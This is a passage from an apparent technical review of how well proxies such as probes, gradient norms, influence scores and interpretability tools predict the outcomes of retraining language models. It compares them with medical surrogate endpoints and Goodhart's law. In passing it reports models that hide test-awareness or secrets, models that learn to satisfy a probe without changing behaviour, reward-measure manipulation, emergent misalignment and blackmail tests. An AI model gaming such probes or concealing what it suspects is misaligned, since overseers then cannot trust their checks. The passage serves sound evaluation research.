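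The table gives their results for the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018.

| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All three probes were about equally accurate on the real tags, but the large network also memorised random tags very well, so its accuracy on the real tags is weaker evidence about ELMo.

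The linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 points against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that a word's identity is easier to read from the first layer, which helps a probe with both tasks.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) found direct evidence that selectivity depends on the model as well as on the probe, since accuracy on a control task dropped substantially when the probes used a model with random weights. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that maximising selectivity favours probes that are bad at memorising, even when a more powerful probe would describe the model better. Control tasks are therefore more useful for identifying problems with a particular probe than for producing a score to maximise.

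Researchers can test whether the information a probe finds in a model came from training by also probing a model with random weights, which is in effect a training run of length zero. *Decodable but Not Actionable* (2026) did this for two properties of geometric constraint problems in eight language models. For the first property, probes on the trained models had F1 scores of 0.68 to 0.72, about 0.2 higher than on models with random weights. For the second, probes scored 0.72 to 0.74 on the trained models and 0.68 to 0.69 on models with random weights. The trained models' scores alone would suggest that the second property was learned better, even though most of its decodability did not come from training.

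### Information that the task does not need

Even a selective probe does not show that a model needs the information the probe detects. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020) tested this by retraining models that read two sentences and decide whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. From 392,702 training pairs, the researchers selected the 69,652 in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. They trained some models on these pairs and others on an equal number of ordinary pairs, then trained probes to distinguish past from present tense in new sentences. They repeated the experiment with whether the subject was singular or plural, and then with the object. The table gives the probes' accuracy for one of the four architectures tested, where guessing would score 50%.

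| Property | Ordinary training pairs (%) | Property held constant in training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.93 | 82.79 |
| Subject number | 79.53 | 78.81 |
| Object number | 76.11 | 75.48 |

Across all architectures and properties, making the property useless lowered the probe's accuracy by at most 2.6 points. The rules for detecting tense agreed with the probing data's labels only 89% of the time, so the selection was imperfect. But a few stray present-tense verbs are very unlikely to explain an accuracy of over 80%.

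Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors that the models started with. Replacing these with random vectors lowered probing accuracy for tense from 82% to 61% in the same architecture. A probe on a fine-tuned model can therefore detect information from pretraining, whether or not fine-tuning made use of it.

Models can also pick up useless information without pretraining. Ravichander and colleagues trained small networks to decide whether two strings of the letters a and b began with the same letter, and inserted a c into a random half of the strings. The c had nothing to do with the answer, but probes detected it well above chance. The probes were less accurate on networks with fewer units, which have less room for irrelevant information.

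### Which features fine-tuned models rely on

Probes do better at predicting which of two useful features a model will adopt. In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) trained language models to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. In one dataset, the target feature was whether the verb agrees with its subject, and the shortcut was whether the noun just before the verb is singular. "The piano teachers of the lawyer wound the handyman" has both features and is grammatical. Changing "wound" to "wounds" leaves only the shortcut and makes the sentence ungrammatical.

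The procedure had four steps:

1. Start with 2,000 training sentences, half with both features and half with neither, so that either feature predicts the label perfectly.
2. Add counterexamples that have only the shortcut, making up between 0% and 50% of the data.
3. Fine-tune the model at each level with three seeds, and find the smallest share of counterexamples at which it classifies new sentences almost perfectly.
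4. Compare this share with how easily the model can learn each feature on its own.

To measure ease of learning, they used the description length, which *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) had introduced for probes. A classifier trains on successively larger parts of the data and predicts the labels of the next part. Each label costs −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability that the classifier gave to the correct answer. A confident correct prediction with p = 0.99 costs 0.014 bits, and a coin toss costs one bit. The total is low if the classifier quickly becomes accurate. Relative extractability is then

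(description length of the shortcut) / (description length of the target),

which is high when the target is the easier feature to learn.

They did this for 20 pairs of features. The table shows each measure's rank correlation with the share of counterexamples needed. "GloVe" in the table means a small network that uses pretrained word vectors.

| Model | Length for target | Length for shortcut | Relative extractability |
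|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.44 | −0.71 | −0.82 |
| RoBERTa | 0.14 | −0.73 | −0.74 |
| T5 | 0.48 | −0.27 | −0.67 |
| GloVe | 0.36 | −0.49 | −0.58 |
| GPT-2 | −0.08 | −0.45 | −0.50 |

The easier the target was relative to the shortcut, the fewer counterexamples the models needed. When the target was easier than the shortcut, T5 tended to adopt it even without counterexamples. The correlations are imprecise because they are based on only 20 pairs. The 95% interval for GPT-2 is roughly −0.8 to −0.1, so the differences between models could be due to chance.

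These results are compatible with those of Ravichander and colleagues. In the past-tense experiment, tense was unrelated to the correct answer, so using it would not have helped models, however easy it was to read. Here both features predicted the label, and ease of learning helped determine which one the model used. The measurements also differ. A probe's final accuracy can be equally high for two features that take very different amounts of data to learn, while the description length reflects that difference.

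An experiment with different amounts of pretraining fits this explanation. *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020) trained versions of RoBERTa on between 1 million and 1 billion words. The models with little pretraining could already represent linguistic features, but when either a linguistic or a surface feature could explain the fine-tuning data, they had a strong bias toward the surface one. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) found a similar bias in reinforcement learning.

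Extractability has limits as a proxy. Lovering and colleagues did not freeze the model when measuring it, so each measurement was itself a series of small fine-tuning runs. For the grammar tasks, they measured the target feature's extractability by training a classifier to separate sentences with both features from sentences with only the shortcut. The counterexamples teach the same distinction, so the proxy is close to a smaller version of the outcome it predicts. Lovering and colleagues also note that they did not change extractability directly, so they have not shown that it causes a model to prefer a feature.

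The method also requires knowing the competing features in advance. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) describes a related measure for image classifiers, called availability. When there were two shortcuts, availability could not detect the one that the network learned later. It also rises with the correlation between shortcut and label, so it mixes the two influences that Lovering and colleagues kept separate.

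### Probes on newer language models

*Behavior and Representation in Open-Weight Large Language Models for Combinatorial Optimization* (2025) confirms that language models can contain information they do not express. Probes recovered numerical features of optimisation problems that the same models failed to give when asked. Classifiers using the activations of five models also chose suitable solving algorithms about as well as classifiers using hand-designed features. The activations are therefore useful to an engineer even if the model doesn't use the information in its answers.

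Fine-tuning can create the same gap. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) fine-tuned models on text from an artificial grammar after deleting some of its rules. The models' behaviour changed quickly, but their representations drifted slowly. The study trained probes only on text that followed the remaining rules, then tested them on text that used a deleted rule in one place. High accuracy therefore meant that the model still represented the deleted rule the same way as the others. Soon after fine-tuning, such a probe could make it seem that nothing had changed.

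None of these experiments repeats the comparison of competing features, so the evidence that extractability predicts reliance still comes mainly from models such as BERT and GPT-2.

### What the gradient norm measures

The gradient norm reduces the gradient to a single number, its length. For a model with two weights and the gradient (3, −4), the norm is √(3² + 4²) = 5. Training moves the weights against the gradient, and one small step with learning rate η lowers the training loss by about

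η ‖g‖²,

where g is the gradient. With η = 0.001, the loss in this example falls by about 0.025. A large norm means that the model can still improve quickly on its training data, and a norm near zero means that it has little left to gain. That is why the norm might predict learning, but the formula says nothing about new data. A model that has memorised its training examples also has a small gradient.

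*Gradient-Weight Alignment as a Train-Time Proxy for Generalization in Classification Tasks* (Hölzl, Rueckert and Kaissis, 2025) compared the gradient norm with accuracy during training on a version of CIFAR10 with labelling mistakes. The network first learned general patterns and later began to memorise the mistakes. The gradient norm had a rank correlation of 0.90 with accuracy on the training images but only 0.24 with accuracy on the validation images. For the gradient norm of the final layer alone, the correlations were 1.0 and about 0.48.

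Even the high correlations are weak evidence that the gradient norm predicts training outcomes, because in this experiment it may only have tracked how long the network had been training. Training accuracy rises almost steadily, so it will correlate with anything else that changes steadily, including the number of epochs completed. Validation accuracy rises and then falls when a network overfits, so a steadily changing quantity cannot follow it.

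Hölzl and colleagues propose measuring the gradient's direction instead. Their score, gradient-weight alignment, is high when the updates for individual examples point in the same direction as the final layer's weights. It correlated at 0.97 with validation accuracy in the same experiment. But when they trained a network on completely random labels, the score rose sharply as the network memorised them, even though accuracy on new images stayed at chance.

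### Predicting conditions left out of the fit

A fairer test asks whether a gradient measure improves on what a researcher already knows, such as how far training has progressed. Murugan (2026), in *Does the LM Head Create a Harmful Gradient Bottleneck?*, ran such a test on small language models. The last layer of a language model, its head, turns a list of D activations into a score for each of V tokens. During training, the error signal has V entries, and the head compresses it to D numbers for the earlier layers. Retained gradient length is the share of the signal's length that survives:

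‖P g‖ / ‖g‖,

where g is the error signal and P keeps only the part that can reach the earlier layers. If g is (3, 4, 12) and only the first two entries get through, the share is 5/13, or 38%. Godey and Artzi had found that it is often only 1–5% in language models. They argued that this harms training, and supported the argument by showing that models with a more restricted head learn less well.

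A restricted head also limits which predictions a model can make. Murugan separated the two effects by retraining a model with 2.26 million parameters under three conditions, with five seeds each. Halving only the number of directions that the error signal could use raised the validation loss by 0.059 (95% interval 0.017 to 0.101). Restricting the head itself to the same degree raised it by 0.180, so about two thirds of that increase came from something other than the narrower error signal. The part of the signal that doesn't reach the earlier layers still trains the head.

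Murugan then tested retained gradient length as a predictor, using 894 saved training points from 37 experimental conditions. The baseline predicted the final loss from ordinary information, including the current loss, training progress, learning rate and model width. Murugan added the gradient measure, fitted the predictor on all conditions but one, and tested it on the one left out. The measure reduced the prediction error by 8.2%, but the 95% interval included zero, running from a 23.0% reduction to a 3.4% increase. For predicting the next stretch of training, it reduced the error by 3.1%, with an interval from an 11.7% reduction to a 5.0% increase.

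These results don't settle whether the measure is useless or quite helpful. The number 894 makes them look more precise than they are, because points from the same run are similar and there are only 37 conditions. The models were also tiny. Still, this design is much more informative than a correlation within one run, because a quantity that only tracked time would not improve on a baseline that already includes training progress.

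### Measures of generalisation

Many other measures are meant to predict how well a model will do on new data, often on the theory that simpler solutions generalise better. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested several of them on checkpoints of OLMo 3, an open language model. The paper measures generalisation with tasks in which following a shallow pattern gives the wrong answer. In one, the model sees arithmetic problems whose answers happen to be 1, 2 and 3, followed by 68 − 60. The correct answer is 8, but a model that continues the pattern answers 4. The 32-billion-parameter model scored 81% on this test after 2.17 trillion training tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 82% after 2.21 trillion, while its scores on ordinary benchmarks stayed stable. A good measure of generalisation should track such changes.

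Wen and colleagues computed each measure at every layer and correlated it with test performance across checkpoints. The sign of the correlation often depended on the layer. On one dataset, the effective dimension of the activations had a correlation of 0.56 with generalisation at one layer and −0.63 at another. On the same dataset, the correlations for a measure of total gradient size reached 0.58 and −0.50. Someone who looked at only one layer could have concluded that simple solutions generalise better or that complex ones do, depending on the layer.

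Many of the measures had correlations of 0.35 to 0.56 at their best layers, averaged over 14 datasets, but random numbers reached 0.4 when the best layer was chosen the same way. Selection alone would be expected to produce a correlation of about 0.4. With 30 checkpoints, for example, the correlation of an unrelated measure has a standard deviation of about 0.19, and the highest of 60 independent attempts would average about 0.43. Choosing the layer on some datasets and testing it on others would avoid this problem.

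Measures can also change when the model's behaviour does not. A model that multiplies its input by two weights, a and b, computes the same function with a = b = 1 as with a = 10 and b = 0.1, but its gradient norm is about seven times as large in the second case. Zhang and Louis found large effects of this kind in practice in *Many generalization measures for deep learning are fragile*. They studied the path norm, which combines the weights along every route through a network, in a ResNet-50 trained on pictures of clothing. With one common optimiser, the path norm was about 100,000 for small training sets and fell steadily as the data grew. With another optimiser, Adam, at the same learning rate, it was about 0.1 and showed no steady trend. Reducing Adam's learning rate to a tenth raised the path norm above 100,000, but the network's test error barely changed.

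A more stable measure can miss differences that matter. Zhang and Louis found that one of the best-regarded measures depended less on the optimiser but had nearly the same value for three image datasets of very different difficulty. A measure based on how often random weights would fit the training data ranked the datasets correctly, but it does not depend on the optimiser or the learning rate, so it cannot predict the effect of changing them. Zhang and Louis recommend that anyone proposing a new measure check for both kinds of failure.

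Direct tests of behaviour did better in Wen and colleagues' experiments. They used their pattern tests to pick one checkpoint that generalised well and one that generalised badly, then gave both the same further training. After training on mathematics, the good checkpoint scored 36.3% on difficult science questions and the bad one 29.8%. After general training, the good one resisted 53% of attacks that begin the model's answer with harmful text, and the bad one 21%. The good checkpoint also did better than the final pretrained model. The experiments compared only a few checkpoints from one training run, but they tested the proxy on the outcome a developer wants to predict.

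The effect of fine-tuning on insecure code also varied by checkpoint, with some becoming more misaligned and others slightly less so. Results from fine-tuning a single checkpoint may therefore poorly predict results for the same model a little earlier or later in pretraining.

### Combining several signals in TuneAhead

Gradient norms can still be useful as one signal among many. *TuneAhead* (Luo, Long et al., 2026) predicts a language model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, before the full fine-tuning run. It describes each planned run with 24 numbers. Fourteen describe the dataset, such as its size and its share of near-duplicates. The other ten come from a trial run of 100 training steps and include the gradient norm, how fast the loss falls and how much it fluctuates. A model made of decision trees predicts the score from these numbers. Luo and colleagues fitted it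 on part of a collection of more than 1,300 fine-tuning runs of Qwen2.5-7B and tested it on 370 others.

| Predictor | Typical error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Extrapolating the loss from the trial run | 7.43 |
| Dataset description only | 3.50 |
| Trial-run signals only | 3.38 |
| Speed at which the loss falls, alone | 3.33 |
| ProxyLM (results from smaller models) | 2.11 |
| TuneAhead, all 24 signals | 1.47 |

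The speed of the early fall in loss predicted the score about as well as all ten trial-run signals together, so the gradient norm and the others added little on their own. The gain came from combining the trial-run signals with the description of the data. If predictions from these two sources had independent errors, averaging them would have given an error of about 2.4 points. The combined model's error was much lower, probably because the meaning of each kind of signal depends on the other. For example, a rapid fall in loss is a good sign on varied data, but on a dataset full of duplicates it may only mean that the model is memorising them.

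The predictor is accurate partly because the outcomes vary widely. Fewer than half of the test runs ended with a score above 50%, and telling a failed run from a successful one is easier than picking the best. Luo and colleagues report how many runs the predictor would select at different thresholds. From those counts, one can calculate that about 97% of the runs predicted to score above 50% did so, compared with only about 28% of those predicted to score above 70%.

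The predictor also does not transfer automatically to other models. Luo and colleagues collected 400 runs of Llama-3-8B and 450 of the much smaller Qwen2-0.5B, and fitted a new predictor for each. Their errors were 5.02 and 3.75 points, compared with 6.76 and 4.00 for ProxyLM.

They also use the predictor to explain why a run is likely to fail. In one case it pointed to unstable training and a high share of duplicates and outliers. They lowered the learning rate, changed the optimiser's settings, removed duplicates and removed outliers, and the score rose from 20.2% to 48.7%. Because they made all four changes at once, the retraining shows that the advice helped but not which part of the diagnosis was correct.

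Whether this saves compute depends on how many runs a developer plans. In Luo and colleagues' illustration, a full run takes about three GPU-hours, so 1,300 runs would take 3,900. Skipping runs with a predicted score below 50% saved 52% of the compute on later candidates, or about 1.5 GPU-hours each. A developer starting without past runs would have to screen about 2,500 candidates to break even, while one who already has records of past runs could benefit much sooner.

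## Validating a proxy and testing it under optimisation

Luo and colleagues had to refit TuneAhead's predictor for each new model, because agreement with retraining on one set of runs did not guarantee agreement on another. The table compares the nine cases, but their agreement figures measure different things and so can't be used to rank the proxies.

| Question | Retraining test | Proxy | Agreement | How the proxy failed |
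|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which pixels carry information about the label? | Hooker and colleagues removed the top-ranked pixels and retrained | Deletion test on the original classifier | Poor: three common methods seemed to work but mostly did worse than random after retraining | Accuracy also fell because the images looked unfamiliar |
| What would change without certain training examples? | Li and colleagues retrained GPT-2 small on random halves of the data | Influence scores | Rank correlation of up to 0.39 | Cheap versions ignore overlap between examples |
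| Which examples cause emergent misalignment? | Paulo and colleagues removed a fifth of the data and trained 12 models | Influence scores, harmfulness classifier | Influence scores gave the right direction; removing the most harmful examples had no clear effect | Scores transferred only partly between models |
| Does text about AI affect alignment? | Tice and colleagues pretrained with and without it | Adding documents late in training | 39–100% of the effect for aligned AI, wrong direction for misaligned AI | The effect depended on the training stage |
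| Has a model forgotten its data? | Khan and colleagues retrained without the data | Membership attack | Rank correlation of −0.14 with distance from the retrained model | The attack scored an original model as more forgetful than a retrained one |
| Will a sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature recur? | Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs | Explanation score | Weak: perfect scores were 4.5 times as common among stable features | Features from untrained models also scored well |
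| Has an SAE found the true features? | Korznikov and colleagues retrained with parts frozen; Chanin used known features | Benchmark scores | Correlations from 0.87 to −0.64 with the direction score | One measure ranked a perfect SAE below flawed ones |
| Do networks of different widths share structure? | Kornblith and colleagues ran a width sweep | Centered kernel alignment | Uncertain, because they did not calibrate the scores | Chance similarity rises with width |
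| What will a model learn or rely on? | Lovering and colleagues fine-tuned with varying counterexamples | Ease of learning each feature | Rank correlation of −0.50 to −0.82 | The proxy requires knowing the competing features |

### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

Medical researchers have a similar problem. Waiting for patients to have heart attacks or die can make a trial last for years, so many trials measure a surrogate endpoint, an earlier outcome that stands in for the one that matters. *Surrogate endpoints* (Ellenberg, 1993) gives high blood pressure as an accepted example. Trials had shown that lowering it reduces heart attacks and strokes, so researchers testing a new blood pressure drug only had to show that the drug lowered blood pressure.

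A plausible surrogate can also be badly wrong. After a heart attack, patients with frequent premature heartbeats are more likely to die, and some drugs suppress these beats. The CAST trial tested whether the drugs also prevented deaths. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* reports that the trial assigned 755 patients to one of two such drugs and 743 to a placebo, and stopped early because total mortality was 2.5 times as high with the drugs (95% interval 1.6 to 4.5).

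In 1989, the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a criterion for a valid surrogate. *Informed decision‐making* gives it in terms of the rate of clinical events over time. In simpler notation, with T for the true outcome, S for the surrogate and Z for the treatment, it requires that

P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S).

Once we know the value of the surrogate (S), the treatment (Z) should give no further information about the outcome (T). For a model, S is the proxy's score, Z is the change in training and T is the behaviour of interest. Anthropic's blackmail test failed this criterion, because a low blackmail rate was much less reassuring in a model trained on scenarios like the test.

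*Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* calls Prentice's criteria important in concept but of limited practical use. One difficulty is that a small experiment may find no remaining effect of treatment only because its results are noisy. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* adds that a surrogate can meet the criteria without having a causal link to the outcome, because the two can share other causes.

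Cancer researchers therefore check surrogates at two levels. Patient-level surrogacy means, for example, that patients whose tumours take longer to grow also live longer, while trial-level surrogacy means that treatments which delay tumour growth more also extend life more. *Assessment of Progression-Free Survival as a Surrogate End Point of Overall Survival* notes that the patient-level correlation may only reflect the natural course of the disease, whatever the treatment. The two levels often give different results. *Trial Design for Cancer Immunotherapy* reports that the trial-level association between progression-free and overall survival is usually weak or moderate. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* lists disease-free survival after colon cancer surgery among the surrogates that have held up.

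In machine learning, each trained model corresponds to a patient, and each comparison of two training recipes to a trial. With p for the proxy, m for the true measurement and Δ for the average change that an intervention D causes, the two correlations are

- model level: corr(p, m) across trained models;
- intervention level: corr(Δp(D), Δm(D)) across interventions.

Suppose that among models trained on the same data, those with higher scores on an honesty probe are more honest. A developer adds documents full of phrases such as "to be frank" to the training data, which raises every model's probe score by ten points without making any model more honest. Probe scores still correlate with honesty as before among models trained with the documents and among those trained without them, but the higher scores wrongly suggest that the documents improved honesty. The gradient norm's correlation with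 training accuracy may likewise reflect only the normal course of training.

Claims about the effects of training need the intervention-level correlation, whose sample size is the number of interventions. If a proxy has a correlation of 0.5 across ten interventions, the 95% interval runs from about −0.19 to 0.86. With 50 interventions, it runs from about 0.26 to 0.68. Training more seeds per intervention makes each effect estimate more precise but doesn't increase the sample size.

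### A validation procedure

1. Write down the target before computing the proxy. Specify the behaviour, the change in training, whether the claim concerns one model or a recipe, and whether the proxy has to predict the size of effects or only their order.
2. Retrain with at least two seeds per intervention and estimate the noise.
3. Run the same evaluation on random choices, untrained models and simple predictors.
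4. Test the proxy on kinds of intervention that played no part in designing it.
5. Optimise the proxy as hard as its users will, then retrain or test the behaviour directly.

Without the second step, researchers may mistake noise for an effect. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated fine-tuning with only the seed changed, and found that results varied between runs about twice as much as the error bars papers usually report would suggest. The proxy can be noisy too. Vary and colleagues found that influence scores depend on the model that produces them, so averaging scores from several models improves their agreement with retraining. This noise lowers the correlation by the same formula as seed noise, with the number of models averaged in place of the number of seeds. Vary and colleagues predicted the agreement of larger ensembles to within 0.008 on three tasks, usually from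 just two models.

To show that an intervention has no important effect, a researcher needs more than a non-significant difference, since three noisy runs rarely give a significant result. An equivalence test checks whether the data rule out every effect larger than a margin chosen in advance. If the margin equals the standard deviation between seeds and the true effect is zero, the test needs about 18 runs per condition for an 80% chance of showing equivalence. This calculation assumes that seed effects are normally distributed. Real ones may not be, so *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) uses real collections of models, including one small network trained with 1,000 seeds.

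Cases where a good measure should find nothing are useful baselines. Chanin tested SAE measures on true features that were too rare for the SAEs to learn. On these features, TPP with N = 100 correlated at 0.75 with the direction score, compared with 0.46 on features the SAEs had room for. This suggests that TPP's positive correlations came partly from something other than how well an SAE had learned the tested features.

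Cases where the right answer is known also help validate a proxy. Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*, tested their measure on models built to be easy or hard to understand. They warn that checking a measure against another convenient task may only show "whether one proxy predicts another". A new SAE score that agrees with SCR, for example, would have passed this weaker check.

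Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, show why the fourth step matters. They gave language models and curve-fitting programs the first 20% of a training run and asked them to predict the rest. They kept each family of related runs entirely in either the test set or the data for fitting predictors, so a predictor could not succeed by recognising a near-copy. They scored predictions by skill, where 0 means no better than repeating the last observed value and 1 is perfect. On the smooth loss curves of pretraining and fine-tuning, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.66 and the best curve fitter 0.62. On the noisier rewards of reinforcement learning, the best language model scored 0.43 and the best curve fitter 0.13.

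Claude Opus 5 scored 0.65 on the loss curves but only 0.31 on sparsely logged runs uploaded by volunteers. No method reliably identified failing runs in advance. Zhao and colleagues also trained models with code changes that took effect only after the observed part of the run, so the early curve could not show the difference. Predicting that the current leader would stay ahead was right for only 46% of 36 pairs. Given a description of the change, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 ordered all 36 correctly. A proxy can therefore work well on changes in learning rate and fail completely on changes that act later.

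### Choosing the best of 100 candidates

Even a valid proxy overstates the quality of whatever it selects. Suppose a developer has 100 candidate models, and the proxy score P and true quality T are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.5, both measured in standard deviations from the average. Then

E[T | P] = 0.5 P.

The highest of 100 normal scores averages about 2.5, so the selected model's true quality averages only about 1.25. This is still an improvement, but there is roughly an 8% chance that the selected model is worse than the average candidate. With 10,000 candidates, the best score rises to about 3.9 and the expected true quality to 1.9, so more selection improves the model but also widens the gap between its score and its quality.

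The developer can correct for this by halving the score or by measuring the chosen model again with an independent test. Repeating the same proxy on new questions removes only the errors caused by the original questions.

This correction assumes normally distributed errors. Suppose a different proxy equals the true quality exactly, except that 1% of candidates contain a flaw that adds ten points to their score. Its correlation with quality is 0.71, better than in the first example. But a set of 100 candidates includes at least one flawed candidate 63% of the time, and a flawed candidate then always wins. So the expected true quality of the winner falls from 1.39 when choosing from ten candidates to 1.09 when choosing from 100.

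*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses this problem by writing the proxy as the goal plus an error. Normally distributed errors cause only a weak problem. But if large errors are common enough compared with large true values, the proxy and the goal can be negatively correlated among the top scorers. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) describes earlier work that also concluded that the outcome depends on how thick the tails of the error and the goal are. An overall correlation gives little information about either tail, so validation should deliberately include candidates with extreme scores.

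### Training directly on a proxy

Selection chooses among models that already exist, but training can produce models unlike any in the validation set. Take a proxy with the original correlation of 0.5,

P = 0.5 T + 0.87 E,

where E is an unrelated property that also raises the score, such as a confident tone. Suppose training raises P to 2.5 with the smallest possible effort, and that effort grows with the square of each change. If T and E are equally hard to change, T rises by 1.25, the same as with selection. If changing T takes ten times as much effort, it rises by only 0.16, and nearly all of the improvement comes from E. The correlation among the original models was the same in both cases, so it could not have warned the developer.

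Goodhart's law is the general observation that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes four mechanisms, following David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant:

- Regressional: the proxy contains error, and choosing high scores also chooses favourable errors, as with the 100 models.
- Extremal: optimisation reaches cases where the usual relationship no longer holds. The masks that made image classifiers recognise objects in a black picture are an example.
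- Causal: the proxy and the goal are correlated without the proxy causing the goal, so changing one leaves the other alone.
- Adversarial: someone manipulates the proxy for their own purposes.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) uses answer length to illustrate the causal kind. Informative answers may tend to be both longer and better, so a learned measure of quality may come to reward length. Optimising that measure then produces longer answers that are no more informative. According to the paper, adversarial behaviour was unlikely in its experiments because the models were too weak, but more capable systems might manipulate the measure.

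Regressional and causal errors need different remedies. Shrinking the score towards the average corrects regressional errors and would have worked in the first selection example. It doesn't correct causal errors, because a developer can lengthen every answer without improving any of them. Interpretability measures have the same weakness, because models trained against a probe can learn to satisfy it without changing their behaviour.

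A developer can test whether a proxy still tracks the true behaviour under optimisation by training several models with increasing pressure on the proxy and measuring the true behaviour of each. If the proxy score keeps improving after the behaviour has levelled off or worsened, the proxy is no longer a useful training target. It may still be useful for monitoring models trained without it.

### Combining a few retraining runs with many proxy values

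A biased proxy can still reduce the number of retraining runs if the question is about an average. Suppose researchers want the average effect of removing one of 1,000 groups of documents. They compute the proxy for all 1,000 and retrain without each of n randomly chosen groups. The control-variate estimate is

estimate = m̄ₙ + w (p̄_all − p̄ₙ),

where m̄ₙ is the average measured effect in the retrained sample, p̄ₙ is the average proxy value in that sample and p̄_all is the average over all the groups. The weight w determines how much to trust the proxy.

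For example, the proxy might predict an average fall in misalignment of 2.0 points for all groups and 2.4 points for the retrained sample, while the measured average for that sample is 1.8. The sample seems to contain groups with unusually large effects, so its measured average should be adjusted downward. With w = 0.5, the estimate is 1.8 + 0.5 × (2.0 − 2.4) = 1.6. If the proxy always overstates the effect by three points, the error cancels in the subtraction.

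*Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) develops this idea into a general way to get valid confidence intervals from a few reliable labels and many machine predictions. The basic version for estimating an average, also described in *PERRY* (2025), sets w to 1. It averages the predictions and adds the average error in the labelled sample. *PPI++* (2023) sets the weight using the data, so the method can rely less on poor predictions.

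With the best weight and ample proxy values, the variance of the estimate is

(1 − ρ²) σ² / n,

where σ² is the variance of single retraining results and ρ is their correlation with the proxy. The table shows how many runs match the precision of 100 runs without a proxy. The last column assumes that the proxy varies as much as the results do.

| Correlation with proxy | Runs needed, best weight | Runs needed, weight of 1 |
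|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 91 | 140 |
| 0.5 | 75 | 100 |
| 0.8 | 36 | 40 |
| 0.95 | 10 | 10 |

A weak proxy saves few retraining runs even when researchers use it correctly, and trusting it fully is worse than ignoring it. Seed noise reduces the savings further because no proxy can predict the random variation between runs. Suppose a proxy has a correlation of 0.8 with results averaged over seeds. With the noise that Vary and colleagues measured on CIFAR10, its correlation with single runs is only 0.38. Matching the precision of 100 runs without the proxy then takes 86 runs with it, compared with 36 if there were no seed noise.

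The retrained sample must be random. If researchers retrain only the groups with the highest influence scores, the errors in that sample won't represent the errors in the rest. They also need to fit the proxy and estimate its errors on different runs, since a fitted predictor looks more accurate on its own training data. They can fit it on half of the runs and use the other half for the correction. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) instead rotates the two roles among the runs, and finds that this gives narrower and more stable intervals.

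These methods estimate the average effect over many interventions. They can't show which single group of documents is the most dangerous, and trying to find that group raises the selection problem again.

### Anthropic's CHIVE study

Some proxies are most useful where nobody can measure the truth. Anthropic, for instance, uses interpretability tools to investigate whether a model suspected it was being tested but did not say so. One way to validate such a tool is to try it on similar questions whose answers are easy to get.

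Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, did this with a system called CHIVE. It looks for causes in a model's prompt instead of its training, so an experiment takes some new responses and no retraining:

1. Sample 30 responses to each of many prompts, mostly from real conversations.
2. Have another model look for unexpected behaviour.
3. Have an agent edit the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and measure how often the behaviour occurs after each edit.
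4. Have an independent judge check how well the results support the proposed explanation.

In one case, Gemma-3-27B gave the wrong range of outputs in 26 of 30 responses explaining a function whose parameters were named "max" and "min". When the agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the error appeared in one of 30 responses. A full investigation costs about $1–2.

Karvonen and colleagues then asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict whether particular edits would change a behaviour. An edit counted as effective if it changed the behaviour's rate by at least 50 percentage points and ineffective if it changed it by at most 15. Some versions of the predictor saw only the conversation, while others could also use a model trained to answer questions about activations, a model trained to describe activations in words, or a sparse autoencoder.

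None of the three tools improved the predictions. This held for two target models, for predictors from three companies, and after Claude Fable 5 had spent a night optimising how the predictors used the tools. The descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but these were mostly visible in the conversation already. For the tool that describes activations in words, the output explicitly described them as cause and effect for only 0.6% of the effective edits.

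The same kinds of tools had helped in earlier tests on models fine-tuned to hide a secret or a strange habit. Such training often leaves an unusual concept in the activations that is absent from the prompt, which makes it easier to find. Success on these artificial cases did not carry over to natural behaviours, much as a surrogate that works for one treatment may fail for another.

CHIVE is itself a proxy, because anyone who can query the model could run the edits instead of predicting their effects. In a blog post about the study, Karvonen and colleagues note that the behaviours it tests are simpler than those in Anthropic's safety reports, which often make claims about what a model believed. They conclude that causal claims from these tools should count only as suggestive evidence. A commentary in *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, the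 forum version of the post, calls the test fair but says it doesn't cover the strongest case for interpretability. The tools might help most when prompt experiments are hardest to run, for example when they need a convincing scenario in which a model could kill someone. That may be true, but errors would also be hardest to notice in those cases.

CHIVE's data can also train models to predict the effects of edits on their own behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues tested such models on prompts containing a planted hint, which were absent from their training, and the models improved there too. This is better evidence of a general skill than a higher score on more CHIVE questions. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) has since used CHIVE to make more training data. A model trained on such data needs a different kind of test because it may have learned what CHIVE questions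 usually look like.

### Extrapolating from small models

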